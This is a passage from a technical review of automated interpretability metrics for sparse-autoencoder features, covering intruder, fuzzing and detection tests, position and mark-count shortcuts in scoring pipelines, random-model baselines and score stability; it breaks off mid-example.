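Two-picture tests of image-recognition networks also work without a written explanation. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for one unit of a network, followed by two new photographs. Participants picked the photograph that strongly activated the unit 92% of the time when the references were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Without references, participants scored close to the chance level of 50%, so they could not identify the answer from the two photographs alone.

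The researchers took both photographs from the extremes of the unit's activations to find out how well people could do at best. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same easy version on 767 units from nine networks and found that people scored about 80% with photographs as references. They then repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs.

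Accuracy fell sharply when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very end of the range. With synthetic references, people scored close to chance. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile, and the units that had been easiest in the original test did not necessarily stay easy. The difficulty of the alternatives can therefore change which units look interpretable, as well as the average score.

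Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair, since photographs that activate a unit less strongly might reflect different behaviour from the references. They found no sign of this, as the activations tapered off smoothly without separate peaks. They also estimated that testing all roughly 7,000 units in one older network would cost about $25,000 in payments to participants, and called for automated measures that agree with human judgements.

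### How intruder detection works

Intruder detection is Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test for text. Each trial contains four passages that activate the feature and one intruder, all 32 tokens long. The four activating passages come from the same randomly chosen tenth of the feature's activation distribution. The intruder comes from a pool of passages that activate other features but not this one, which avoids the mislabelled distractors in EleutherAI's test with neighbouring features.

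In the four activating passages, double angle brackets mark the active tokens. In the intruder, they mark random tokens, because a passage with no marks would be easy to spot. The number of tokens marked in the intruder is the average number of active tokens in the other passages, rounded down.

For the feature that is active on units of time in cooking instructions, a trial might contain four recipes with "minutes" or "hours" marked and one intruder, a passage about a librarian with "library" marked. The evaluator, a person or a language model, reads the five passages in a numbered list and gives the intruder's number. A language model also gets some worked examples and starts each trial in a fresh session. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time. The feature's score is the evaluator's accuracy, averaged over the ten levels of activation strength.

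### Results with people and language models

The main experiments used four autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves, on 105 features with about 10 to 20 trials each. They found the intruder in 64% of trials, which is 55% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On the most strongly activating passages, they found it 78% of the time. Their accuracy was over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

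Weakly activating passages were harder, but accuracy stayed well above chance even for the weakest tenth. The most interpretable features scored above 75% at every activation strength. Weak activations therefore carry some information, at least for these features.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Its scores were mostly lower, so there is little sign that it used patterns people couldn't see. The human baseline is narrow, though, because it comes from two people who knew the purpose of the test. The choice of model also matters greatly. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder in only 27% of trials, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly dismiss many features.

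Paulo and Belrose also compared intruder scores with scores from tests that use an explanation. The Pythia dictionary in the table comes from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a model component's output from its input.

| Model and evaluator | Features | Correlation with fuzzing | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M, people | 105 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
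| SmolLM2 135M, language model | 105 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B, language model | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 160M, language model | 230 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Intruder scores agree better with fuzzing scores than with detection scores in every row, probably in part because intruder tests and fuzzing both show marked tokens. Detection scores depend more on whether the surrounding text is enough to recognise the feature.

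In another experiment, all five passages activated the same feature, but one had a different activation strength. If features were simply on or off and had one meaning each, nobody should be able to identify that passage except by guessing. Llama 70B identified it in 51% of trials when it came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four came from the strongest. When the strengths were reversed, it was right only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the strongest passage was the clearest example of the pattern and one of the weak passages looked more out of place. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be both purely on/off and limited to one meaning.

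They also adapted the vector-similarity method described earlier to check whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. With a standard embedding model, the scores correlated at only 0.42 with the human intruder scores. After they trained the embedding model on a related task with marked passages, the correlation rose to 0.78. For images, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a coherence measure that doesn't need an outside model.

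### Combining intruder and detection scores

A feature's intruder score and its explanation's detection score can together help to locate a fault.

| Intruder score | Detection score | Likely meaning | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The passages share a pattern, and the explanation separates them from the distractors | Test the explanation on close distractors |
| High | Low | The passages share a pattern, but the explanation misses it, the scorer misapplies it, or it is visible only with marks | Check the fuzzing score, then rewrite the explanation |
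| Low | High | The explanation covers several patterns, or the intruder judge is too weak | Try a stronger judge and look for separate meanings |
| Low | Low | The judge cannot see a pattern in short passages | Check the judge, then study the feature's effect on the output |

The two scores often conflict. If both are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.56 means that about 31% of features are above the median on one test and below it on the other. Some of these conflicts are only noise, because every score comes from a limited number of trials.

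A high intruder score with a low detection score is the clearest reason to try another explanation. The food feature described earlier is probably an example, because a second explanation scored far higher than the vague first one. The feature on "is", whose explanation did well in fuzzing but badly in detection, would be harder to diagnose. Like fuzzing, an intruder test shows the marks, so the feature might well score high, and only the low detection score would reveal that the explanation misses the context.

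The opposite combination, a high detection score with a low odd-one-out score, can occur when a feature has several unrelated meanings. Suppose the evaluator can tell whether two passages belong together, and guesses at random among the passages that match no other in the list. A feature with one meaning would score 100%. With two equally common meanings the expected score is 75%, and with four it is 46%, because the four activating passages often don't match each other. An explanation that lists all four meanings could still score close to 1 in detection.

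In a study of proteins, one feature had a weak intruder score but a well-supported description. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 141 features of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure. Instead of text, the judge saw short stretches of protein sequence with some amino acids highlighted. The feature scored 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.5, but a database of known binding sites supported the description that it responds to places where a protein binds zinc.

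Passing the intruder test didn't guarantee a correct description either. For the 17 features that passed, every claim about the type of amino acid held up. Claims about the context, such as the function of that part of the protein, held up in only 11 of the 16 cases that Jedryszek and Crook could test. They treat whether a feature's examples are coherent, whether the examples can be described and whether the description is predictive as separate questions.

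Two low scores suggest that rewriting the explanation is unlikely to help, but they don't prove that the feature is meaningless. The feature's pattern may need more than 32 tokens of context, or it may be one of the features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. The judge may also be failing for a trivial reason. Jedryszek and Crook tried their judge on 20 control features known to respond to particular amino acids. It found the intruder in only 17% of trials when it was limited to 16 tokens per answer, but in 97% when the limit was raised to 512.

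### Where the intruder comes from

An intruder is a distractor, so the problem of choosing non-activating text remains even without an explanation. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the evaluator can spot an intruder from an unrelated passage just by noticing that the word "stop" is missing. If the intruder were "the bus stop" with "stop" marked, the evaluator would have to notice the words before it.

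Jedryszek and Crook found strong evidence of such a shortcut. They wrote a simple rule that looked for the odd one out using only the highlighted amino acids. Over 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the language model. It also passed 16 of the 17 features that the language model had passed. The type of amino acid is a legitimate pattern, but a judge can evidently pass these features without understanding the context. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same highlighted amino acids to test for context.

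In tests on text, an evaluator might also find the intruder from the positions of its marks, without reading the passage. Paulo and Belrose note that some features are active on several adjacent tokens. Random marks in the intruder will usually be scattered. Marking a run of adjacent tokens in the intruder would remove this clue.

Close intruders would make the test harder, but a low score might then reflect only the choice of intruder, as with close distractors in detection. Chang and colleagues suspected this problem in the correlated topic model.

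A test with unrelated intruders also can't detect that a feature has low sensitivity. The four activating passages may look coherent, but the test never includes similar passages on which the feature is inactive.

### Patterns that nobody has stated

A group of passages can have something in common that no short explanation captures. Paulo and Belrose see this as a reason to use the test, because a feature can then count as interpretable even if nobody has found the right words for it. But someone who wants to search a dictionary of 100,000 features for those related to medical advice needs descriptions. For that purpose, a high intruder score only shows that a description may be worth looking for.

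The evaluator may also have found the wrong pattern. In the cooking example, someone who noticed only that four passages were recipes would get the trial right without noticing the units of time. The answer is just a number, so it doesn't show which pattern the evaluator used. An explanation states a pattern, which researchers can test on other recipes or other passages about time.

Intruder detection also needs more text for the same precision. For a feature that scores halfway between chance and perfect, 100 intruder trials give a rescaled score with a standard error of about 0.06. Those trials contain 500 passages, while a detection test reaches the same standard error with 200.

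## Whether scorers need the explanation to score well

In the intruder test on proteins, a rule based only on the highlighted amino acids did slightly better than the language model. Fuzzing also shows the scorer marked tokens, and a pipeline can place those marks in a way that reveals the answers. A scorer could then do well without using the explanation, and its score would not be evidence that the explanation is right.

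### Where the wrong marks go

A fuzzing distractor needs marks on tokens that the explanation should not fit. In its 2024 version of the test, EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation distribution and marked five correctly and two incorrectly, giving 50 correct items and 20 distractors. In each distractor, it marked $N$ randomly chosen inactive tokens, where $N$ was the average number of marked tokens across all passages.

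The test Neuronpedia describes puts random marks in non-activating text instead. EleutherAI's delphi software now offers both options and uses non-activating text by default. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*. Half of their items are activating passages with correct marks, a quarter are activating passages with wrong marks, and a quarter are non-activating passages with random marks.

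The mix of wrong marks affects which explanations score well. In the earlier cooking example, the explanation "cooking instructions" fails when the wrong marks are inside recipes and passes when they are in other text. With the even split that Kurochkin and colleagues use, it would score 0.75.

EleutherAI's scorers mostly judged correctly marked passages the same way in fuzzing as in detection, but they had trouble with wrongly marked ones. EleutherAI wrote that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", but gave no figure. It suspected that the task was too hard and found this worrying, because random wrong marks should be easy to spot.

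Another possible reason is that the scorers judged the passage and largely ignored the marks. A recipe that says "simmer for twenty minutes" fits the explanation "units of time in cooking instructions" wherever the marks are. A scorer that accepted all 70 items for this reason would get a balanced accuracy of 0.5. It also could not use a clue in EleutherAI's design, in which every distractor had the same number of marks while the number in correctly marked passages varied.

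### A rule that checks only the centre token

Chen measured how well a rule can do on such items when it may use the positions of tokens and marks, but not the explanation or the words of the passage. Researchers run similar checks on datasets in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that sees only the second sentence should do no better than chance. If it does better, the dataset contains an unintended clue.

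Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing runs. Chen took the 1,001 runs for 500 random features from one GPT-2 small dictionary. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B each scored 500 of these runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored one.

| How the answers were produced | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 |
| "Yes" unless the item has the distractors' number of marks | 0.969 |
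| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the explanation | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with the explanation | 0.812 |
| All 1,001 language-model runs | 0.838 |

The centre rule beat Gemini on 312 runs and lost on 59. It beat Llama on 437 and lost on 23.

The rule works because of how the pipeline crops and marks passages. Nearly all stored passages are 17 tokens long. The pipeline cuts activating passages around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the peak, so the peak is always marked.

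The pipeline marks a fixed number of tokens in each distractor, at positions chosen by a random-number generator. It resets the generator to the same seed each time, so all of a feature's distractors have marks in the same places, which rarely include the ninth token.

The number of marks also helps distinguish activating passages from distractors. The pipeline calculates the average number of active tokens in an activating passage, rounds up, and gives every distractor that many marks. But in activating passages it does not mark tokens below 0.3 of the peak. Distractors therefore average 3.6 marks and activating passages 1.9, although Neuronpedia describes the proportions as the same. The count rule never accepts a distractor, because all of a feature's distractors have the same number of marks. Its score of 0.969 implies that it misses about 6% of activating passages, those with the same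 number of marks as the distractors.

The next table shows six invented items for one feature.

| Item | Positions of the marks | Correct answer | Centre rule | Count rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passage 1 | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Activating passage 2 | 9, 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Activating passage 3 | 8, 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Activating passage 4, with its peak off centre | 4 | yes | no | yes |
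| Distractor 1 | 3, 7, 12, 15 | no | no | no |
| Distractor 2 | 3, 7, 12, 15 | no | no | no |

The result for the centre rule depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia kept the passages, activations and scorers' answers but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. An error in the inferred seed would change only the positions of the marks in distractors. If those positions were uniformly random, about 21% of distractors would have a mark on the centre token (3.6 marks on 17 tokens), and the centre rule's expected score would be 0.880. The rule would then beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not reliably more than half.

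The count rule doesn't use positions, so its score is the more secure of the two. Both results come from a single-author preprint, and most of the evidence comes from one dictionary, the only one for which Chen found many stored runs.

### The same problem in other pipelines

Chen found a smaller, newer set of 27 runs on Neuronpedia, covering 12 features of Gemma 2 2B. The passages in these runs are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule is almost useless. The count rule still works, because distractors have 19.9 marks on average, compared with 9.2 for activating passages, and it beat the language models on 24 of the 27 runs.

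The current version of delphi has a different flaw. Chen used its code to build items for 50 of the GPT-2 features, with passages of 32 tokens. By default the peak can fall anywhere in the passage, but the code always marks the 25th token of a distractor. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" unless the 25th token is marked therefore has a hit rate of 0.957 and no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

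Delphi also has a centring setting that aligns the peak of every activating passage with the 25th token. The code for this setting is inverted, so users have to turn it off to get centred passages. With centred passages, nearly every item has a mark on the 25th token, and the rule scores at chance. However, distractors have extra marks at fixed positions, including the last token, and a rule that checks the last token scores 0.994. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic.

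| Items | Best rule that checks one position | Count rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default | 0.978 | 0.944 | not run |
| delphi, centred passages | 0.994 | 0.935 | not run |

None of these rules applies to detection, because the passages are unmarked. They don't apply to SAEBench either, which also cuts its passages around the peak but shows them without marks. On the first 50 GPT-2 features in the dictionary, Chen ran detection with Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.803 with the real explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones, so its detection score depended on the explanation.

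### How much the marks can reveal

The best possible score from the marks alone depends on how differently the pipeline marks activating items and distractors. Let $s$ be any fact about an item's marks, such as their number or their exact positions. Let $p_+(s)$ be the share of activating items with the value $s$, and let $p_-(s)$ be the share of distractors with that value. A rule based on $s$ answers "yes" with some probability $g(s)$ between 0 and 1, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are

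$$h=\sum_s g(s)\,p_+(s),\qquad f=\sum_s g(s)\,p_-(s)$$

The difference between the two rates is

$$h-f=\sum_s g(s)\,\bigl[p_+(s)-p_-(s)\bigr]$$

This sum is largest if the rule answers "yes" for every value that is more common among activating items and "no" for every other value. It then equals the sum of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. The positive and negative differences cancel overall, so TV is also half the sum of their absolute values:

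$$\text{TV}=\sum_{s:\,p_+(s)>p_-(s)}\bigl[p_+(s)-p_-(s)\bigr]=\frac{1}{2}\sum_s\bigl|p_+(s)-p_-(s)\bigr|$$

Balanced accuracy is $(1+h-f)/2$, so no rule that uses only $s$ can do better than

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

Suppose the numbers of marks in a test have the following invented distribution.

| Number of marks | Activating items | Distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
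| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.55 |

The positive differences add up to 0.70, so the upper limit is 0.85. The rule "yes if there are one or two marks" reaches it, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. If the distractors had the same distribution as the activating items, TV would be zero and every rule based on the number of marks would score 0.5. This rule, for example, would accept 80% of both.

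To rule out every rule that scores above chance using only the marks, the complete pattern of marks must have the same distribution in activating items and distractors. Matching the average number of marks is not enough. If half of the activating items have one mark, the other half have three, and every distractor has two, the averages are equal but TV is 1. A rule that answers "no" only to items with two marks would then get everything right. Matching the whole distribution of counts is not enough either, because the positions of the marks could still differ.

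The limit is different for tests that report an AUC, as van der Ben and colleagues do for fuzzing. A rule that rates items by their marks can reach an AUC of at most $1-(1-\text{TV})^2/2$. In the table's example, this limit is 0.955, and giving higher ratings to items with fewer marks yields an AUC of 0.91. When the distributions are identical, the limit is again 0.5.

### Whether the scorers used the marks

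A rule can exploit a clue that the scorers didn't use, as happened in the older simulation test. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Chen scored a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none elsewhere. Across 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this clue.

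The most informative fuzzing items are those where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, because a scorer can get them right by reading the explanation but not by following the rule. In the first 50 GPT-2 features, each scorer had only 16 such items: 11 activating passages without a mark on the centre token and five distractors with one.

| Scorer | Accepted, activating with centre mark | Accepted, activating without centre mark | Accepted, distractors with centre mark |
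|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 9 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79% | 9 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 10 of 11 | 0 of 5 |

The scorers gave the correct answer on most of these items, so there is no sign that they followed the centre mark. But the sample is tiny, and an acceptance rate of 9 in 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 98%. The five distractors may also all belong to one feature, since the pipeline marks all of a feature's distractors in the same places.

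The scores are also evidence that the scorers did not rely heavily on the centre mark. A scorer that did would have accepted almost all activating passages with a centre mark, but the language models rejected between a fifth and a third of them. They also did no better on features where the centre rule does well. The rank correlations between their balanced accuracy and the rule's were between −0.20 and −0.17, not distinguishable from zero.

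It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. Their scores were somewhat higher on features where the count rule does well. The rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.31 are unlikely to be due to chance, but the ordinary correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19 and could be. Chen notes that even a real relationship might not mean the scorers counted marks, because some features may have sharper activations that make both the rule and the scorers more accurate.

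Extra marks can also help a scorer that reads the explanation properly. Under Paulo and colleagues' prompt, an item is correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. Suppose the explanation is broad enough to fit 30% of random tokens. A distractor with two marks then passes by chance 9% of the time, and one with four marks less than 1% of the time. Going from two marks to four would therefore raise balanced accuracy by about 0.04, even if the scorer ignored the number of marks. The higher score would still exaggerate how precise the explanation is.

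A more direct test is to give the scorer the wrong explanation. In Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test, explanations from other features had a median score of 0.51. If the scorer had been answering from the marks alone, the wrong explanations should have scored about as well as the right ones. But nobody has shown that those items contained the clues that Chen found. Repeating the test on Neuronpedia's items with the same language models would be more informative.

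Even this test could miss a scorer that uses the marks only to decide close cases. Such a scorer might reject every item when the explanation is clearly wrong, and so score 0.5. When the explanation is roughly correct, it might accept items with few marks and reject those with many, so its score would depend on both the explanation and the marks.

Chen proposes a strict standard, under which a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and shuffling the explanations lowers its score to that rule's level or below. This would prevent researchers from treating 0.84 as impressive on items where a trivial rule scores 0.98. But a scorer can fail the standard and still be using the explanations. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev's average correlation was 0.197 when it had the real explanations and 0.017 when they were shuffled,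 so it clearly relied on them, even though the rule based on the order of the passages scored higher.

A model trained on such items is more likely to pick up the clues. Chen trained a small text model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using stored passages from 360 features. On 100 new features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. The same kind of model trained without explanations still reached 0.438, or 83% of that. It could have learned where activations usually occur and which kinds of words tend to activate features. On ordinary text without centred peaks, the correlation for the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193. The language models in the stored runs were not trained on these items, but fine-tuning a scorer on them would risk teaching it the position of the peak.

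### Whether the clues change which features score best

If a flaw in the test raises every feature's score by the same amount, researchers can still use the scores to rank features. Chen checked whether the centred peaks change the ranking, but only for simulation scoring, so that check doesn't involve marks or the language models that produced the fuzzing scores.

Jev predicted activations for 49 features on two sets of passages. The first set was Neuronpedia's passages, which are centred on the peak activation. For the second, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. A fixed prediction of 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere had an average correlation with the activations of about 0.72 in the first set and 0.003 in the second.

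Before the analysis, Chen decided to count the centred passages as harmful if Jev's scores on them had a higher rank correlation with the fixed prediction's scores than with Jev's own scores on the web text. The correlations were 0.51 with the fixed prediction and 0.73 with the web text scores, so the test did not show harm.

It also could not rule out harm. Chen tried the criterion on artificial rankings that mixed the effect of centring with Jev's web-text scores. It detected harm in four of five trials when centring had a weight of 0.6, and in every trial only when the weight was at least 0.7, so it could easily miss a smaller distortion.

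A further test compared 105 explanations of the same 49 features. For 36 features, the same explanation scored best on both sets of passages. The differences on the other 13 may be noise, because the best explanation differed about as often between two random halves of a single set.

Jev's average correlation was 0.478 on the centred passages and 0.331 on the web text, and 44 of the 49 features had lower correlations on the web text. Centring may be only part of the reason, because the web passages were also longer and a larger share of them were random text.

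### Removing the clues

The simplest way to fix the marks is to copy them from activating passages. For each distractor, the pipeline would choose a random activating passage of the same length for the same feature and mark the distractor in the same positions. The marks would then have the same distribution in both groups, so any rule based only on them would have an expected score of 0.5. Chen derives this method but has not built or scored any items with it, so nobody knows how much it would change language models' fuzzing scores.

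Copying marks works for non-activating text but causes a problem for distractors made from activating passages. If every peak is on the ninth token, the copied marks will include the ninth token, which is also active in the new passage, so the distractor would have a correct mark. The pipeline would have to cut the passages so that the peak can fall anywhere, and still check for copied marks that land on active tokens.

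Even with matched marks, the marked words would still contain clues. Random marks often land on words such as "of" and "the". The marked words in activating passages may also resemble each other, as "minutes" and "hours" do. A scorer that sees several items in one prompt could detect the resemblance without the explanation. Testing the same items with shuffled explanations would show whether such clues are enough for a high score.

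Chen built passages without centred peaks. Joining four stored passages into a longer one was not enough, because the peaks were still at the centres of the four pieces. An early attempt to vary the cutting points put too many peaks near the ends of the passages, so Chen discarded it. In the final version, a prediction that always placed the peak at the same position had an average correlation of only 0.015 with the activations, even when the best position was chosen after the fact.

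The text used to compute the activations must also include the token that marks its beginning. When Chen recalculated the activations of Neuronpedia's passages, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 with this token and 0.082 without it. When the token is missing, the first ordinary token takes over its role and gets an unusually large internal value, and most of the autoencoder's activity then falls on that token.

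On the final passages, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than most scorers, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. Both models therefore used the explanations for simulation when the position of the peak provided no clue.

### Passages that the explainer has already seen

Chen also found that EleutherAI's *delphi* (2024) tests explanations partly on the passages used to write them. According to its documentation, the software divides passages into a training set for the explainer and a test set for the scorer. But the code resets its random-number generator to the same seed for both selections. In the items Chen built, 10 of the 50 activating test passages for every feature had also been shown to the explainer.

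A scorer still needs the explanation despite this overlap. However, the overlap can raise the score of an explanation that fits the explainer's examples better than it fits the feature's other passages, in detection as well as fuzzing. The effect is limited because four fifths of the activating test passages are still new. If the scorer accepts 70% of the new passages and all ten of the old ones, the measured hit rate is 0.76 and balanced accuracy is too high by 0.03. This error is small compared with the noise in a single feature's score, but it always goes in the same direction, so averaging over many features would not remove it.

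## Whether scores can be compared across features, dictionaries and papers

Researchers use detection and fuzzing scores to judge individual explanations, to find the most interpretable features in a dictionary, and to argue that one way of training autoencoders produces more interpretable features than another. A test that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for the others.

### What each use requires

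Suppose researchers test feature $i$ of dictionary $D$ with set-up $s$, meaning a particular corpus, scorer, kind of distractor and so on. A simple model of the score is

$$y_{is}=\mu_D+b_i+c_s+e_{is}$$

Here $\mu_D$ is the dictionary's average and $b_i$ is the feature's lasting difference from that average. The set-up shifts all scores by $c_s$, and $e_{is}$ is noise that affects only this feature in this test.

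To judge one explanation, researchers need to know how the set-up affects its score and keep the noise small. Scoring unrelated explanations on the same kind of items helps show the set-up's effect. If researchers only want to know which of two explanations of one feature is better, they can avoid much of the problem by testing both on the same passages.

The shift $c_s$ doesn't affect the ranking of features, because it is the same for every feature. For the ranking to be useful, the lasting differences $b_i$ have to be large compared with the noise and have to reflect how good the explanations are. Repeated testing cannot check the second condition. For instance, random distractors are much harder for a feature tied to the common word "is" than for one tied to "stop". The "stop" feature would have this advantage in every test, so the advantage would look like a stable property of the feature.

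In a comparison of two dictionaries, $b_i$ and $e_{is}$ average out as the number of tested features grows, but $c_s$ does not. It cancels only if both dictionaries are tested with the same set-up and the set-up affects them equally. Scores from different papers rarely meet this condition. Researchers also need a reason to think that a higher average means a better dictionary, and experiments with random networks have cast doubt on that.

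### Random autoencoders and random transformers

In tests by Paulo and colleagues, an untrained autoencoder scored only slightly above chance, far below a trained one. This suggests that features need training to score well, but two later studies seem to contradict that conclusion.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced every parameter with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another, they randomized everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They also used each model as it was before training. They trained autoencoders on each version and tested 100 features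 per autoencoder with fuzzing, using Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer.

The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest model their AUCs overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a token got a new random vector each time it occurred. Scores in this control were close to chance.

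The control suggests an explanation. A random transformer still receives the same vector every time the word "minutes" appears, and some trace of that vector survives in its later layers. An autoencoder trained on those layers can learn a feature for the trace, even though the transformer itself has learned nothing. "The word 'minutes'" is then a correct explanation of the feature and deserves a high score.

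To check whether the features differed in kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, and the control had consistently high entropy although its features were meaningless. Still, the entropy results and the scores together indicate that fuzzing gives similar scores to simple token features and more complex ones.

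Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one baseline, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, they could change during training, but their cosine similarity to the starting values had to remain at least 0.8. In a third baseline, the vectors of the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, stayed random while the activation thresholds and the decoder were trained.

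The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 74,000 features. For 200 random features from each dictionary, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation based on up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly, then used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating passages. Fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90 accuracy, and soft-frozen ones averaged 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). With a random encoder, roughly 30% of features scored above 0.7.

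| Source | Language model | Autoencoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | trained | untrained | medians of 0.55 (fuzzing) and 0.54 (detection) |
| Korznikov and colleagues | trained | random encoder, learned thresholds and decoder | about 30% of features above 0.7 (detection) |
| Korznikov and colleagues | trained | learned encoder, decoder kept near random | mean of 0.87 or 0.88 (detection) |
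| Heap and colleagues | random | trained | close to a trained model's scores, except in small models (fuzzing) |

These results may be compatible. Scores were high when the encoder could learn from activations with recurring patterns, and much lower when the encoder was random. The decoder should matter less, because a detection test depends only on when a feature is active.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen vector can become far more similar to a chosen direction than a random vector typically is. The autoencoder may not have to reach a similarity of 0.8 with an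 arbitrary true feature to learn a describable pattern, though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the vectors are extremely unlikely to get that close.

The interpretability scores don't fully support the conclusion that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The scores come from a single run. If they varied between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of 200 features would have a standard error of 0.01. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 would then probably be real, though small.

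Both studies still undermine the common inference that a high average score means the language model learned the features in training or uses them for anything. A high average shows only that short descriptions can predict the activity of many features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training their restricted baselines alongside any new kind of autoencoder, on the same data and with the same settings, and reporting the gap between them. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomized models.

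### Repeating a test with one thing changed

van der Ben and colleagues examined whether scores are stable enough for comparisons in the first place. They used Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They scored the explanations with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the measure of whether strong activations fall on text that fits the description. They then repeated the tests with different choices:

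| Choice | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Corpus | the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw of activating passages | five random sets of 10, from the 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording of the explanation | the original and three paraphrases |

Gemini Flash was the scorer in every experiment. The activating passages were the ten strongest for each feature, except in the experiment on draws. A separate experiment compared three kinds of autoencoder with everything else fixed.

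The main measure of stability was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between features and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of one feature's score when researchers repeat the test. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time, and an ICC of 0 means that the scores carry no lasting information about which features are better. Suppose four features have these scores in two draws:

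| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |

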